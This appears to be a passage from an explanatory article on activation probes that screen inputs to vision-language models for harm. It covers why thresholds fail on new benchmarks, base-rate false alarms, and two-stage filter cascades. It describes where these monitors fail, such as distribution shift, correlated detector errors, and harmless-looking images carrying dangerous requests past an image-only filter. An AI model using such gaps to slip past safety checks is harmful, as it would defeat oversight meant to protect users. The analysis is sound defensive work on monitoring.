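### Why a new threshold cannot repair a bad ranking

Zhang and colleagues also tested their visual-token probes on a benchmark not used in training, and the AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.67. With their old thresholds, probes trained on MSSBench flagged 55.0% to 79.5% of the harmless inputs in VSCBench instead of the intended 5%.

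An invented example shows why these are different problems. Suppose a probe's threshold is 3.5:

| Pictures | Scores of harmless inputs | Scores of harmful inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 |
| New benchmark, scores shifted | 11, 12, 13 | 14, 15, 16 |
| New benchmark, ranking damaged | 11, 13, 15 | 12, 14, 16 |

On both new benchmarks, the old threshold flags everything. If the scores have only shifted, a threshold of 13.5 separates the groups perfectly again. If the ranking is damaged, a threshold that catches all three harmful inputs also flags two of the three harmless ones, and a threshold with no false alarms catches only one harmful input. Rescaling the scores with an increasing function doesn't fix the ranking, because it keeps them in the same order.

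The measurements fit the damaged case. After Zhang and colleagues reset the thresholds using harmless examples from the new benchmark, the false alarm rate returned to about 5%, but the probes detected only 6.4% to 14.4% of the harmful inputs. A detector that flags 5% of inputs at random would detect 5% of the harmful ones. Choosing the thresholds with the test labels raised detection only to between 6.9% and 14.8%. The direction w has to change, which requires labelled harmful examples from the new source.

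### When harmful pictures are rare

Even a detector that keeps its ranking can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives one million images, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate gives:

| | Images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 49,950 |

Of the 50,850 flagged images, only 900 are harmful, a precision of 1.8%. For half the flagged images to be harmful at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

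This problem doesn't show up on benchmarks because a large share of their examples are harmful. The same detector has an F1 of 0.92 when harmful and harmless images are equally common, but only 0.03 on the million images. Published error rates give similar results. If Zhang and colleagues' probe performed as it did on MSSBench with Qwen3-VL-8B, detecting 29.9% of harmful inputs with a false alarm rate of 2.2%, it would find 299 harmful images and raise about 22,000 false alarms.

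A precision of 1.8% is unacceptable if every alarm blocks a user. It may be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a closer check.

### A cheap filter followed by a careful check

Developers of text models already combine detectors in this way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper, reports that probes reading a middle layer of a deployed language model performed better than language models used as classifiers, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. By contrast, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes as less accurate on their own than such classifiers, which is why developers often add a classifier as a second stage. It also notes that checking every word as the model writes is practical only if the probe is part of the software that runs the model. Neither paper shows how well probes would detect harmful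 images.

Suppose the second check receives only the 50,850 flagged images, detects 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It confirms 855 harmful images and leaves about 500 false alarms, so precision rises from 1.8% to 63%. At the speeds Zhang and colleagues measured on Qwen3-VL-8B, the probe would take about 4 minutes to screen a million images, and the safety pass would take about 81 minutes to check the flagged ones. Running the safety pass on every image would take almost 27 hours.

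The second check cannot catch the 100 harmful images that the first filter missed, so overall detection is at most 90%. The second check also misses some images, which lowers detection to 85.5%. The developer can lower the first filter's threshold to miss fewer images, but the second check then has to process more of them.

The gain in precision also depends on the two detectors making different mistakes. If both confuse red paint with blood, the second will confirm many of the first one's false alarms. If it confirmed 20% of them instead of 1%, about 10,000 false alarms would remain and precision would be only 8%.

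In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, two-step designs did worse than this example suggests. Requiring both detectors to agree lowered the false alarm rate to between 0.0% and 1.1%, but detection on SmolVLM2 fell from 34.9% to 4.2% on VSCBench and from 40.3% to 16.9% on MSSBench. They also tried having the second detector check everything the first had not flagged. This sent over 90% of the inputs to the slower second detector, so it saved little time, and it detected less than the better detector did alone.

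For situational harm, where the first filter reads matters more than its threshold. A picture of a clean kitchen knife gives an image-only filter nothing to flag, so a dangerous request about the knife would never reach a second check that could detect the danger. To catch such requests, the first filter would have to read the last token of the prompt, or the system would have to send requests to the second check without relying on the picture's score.
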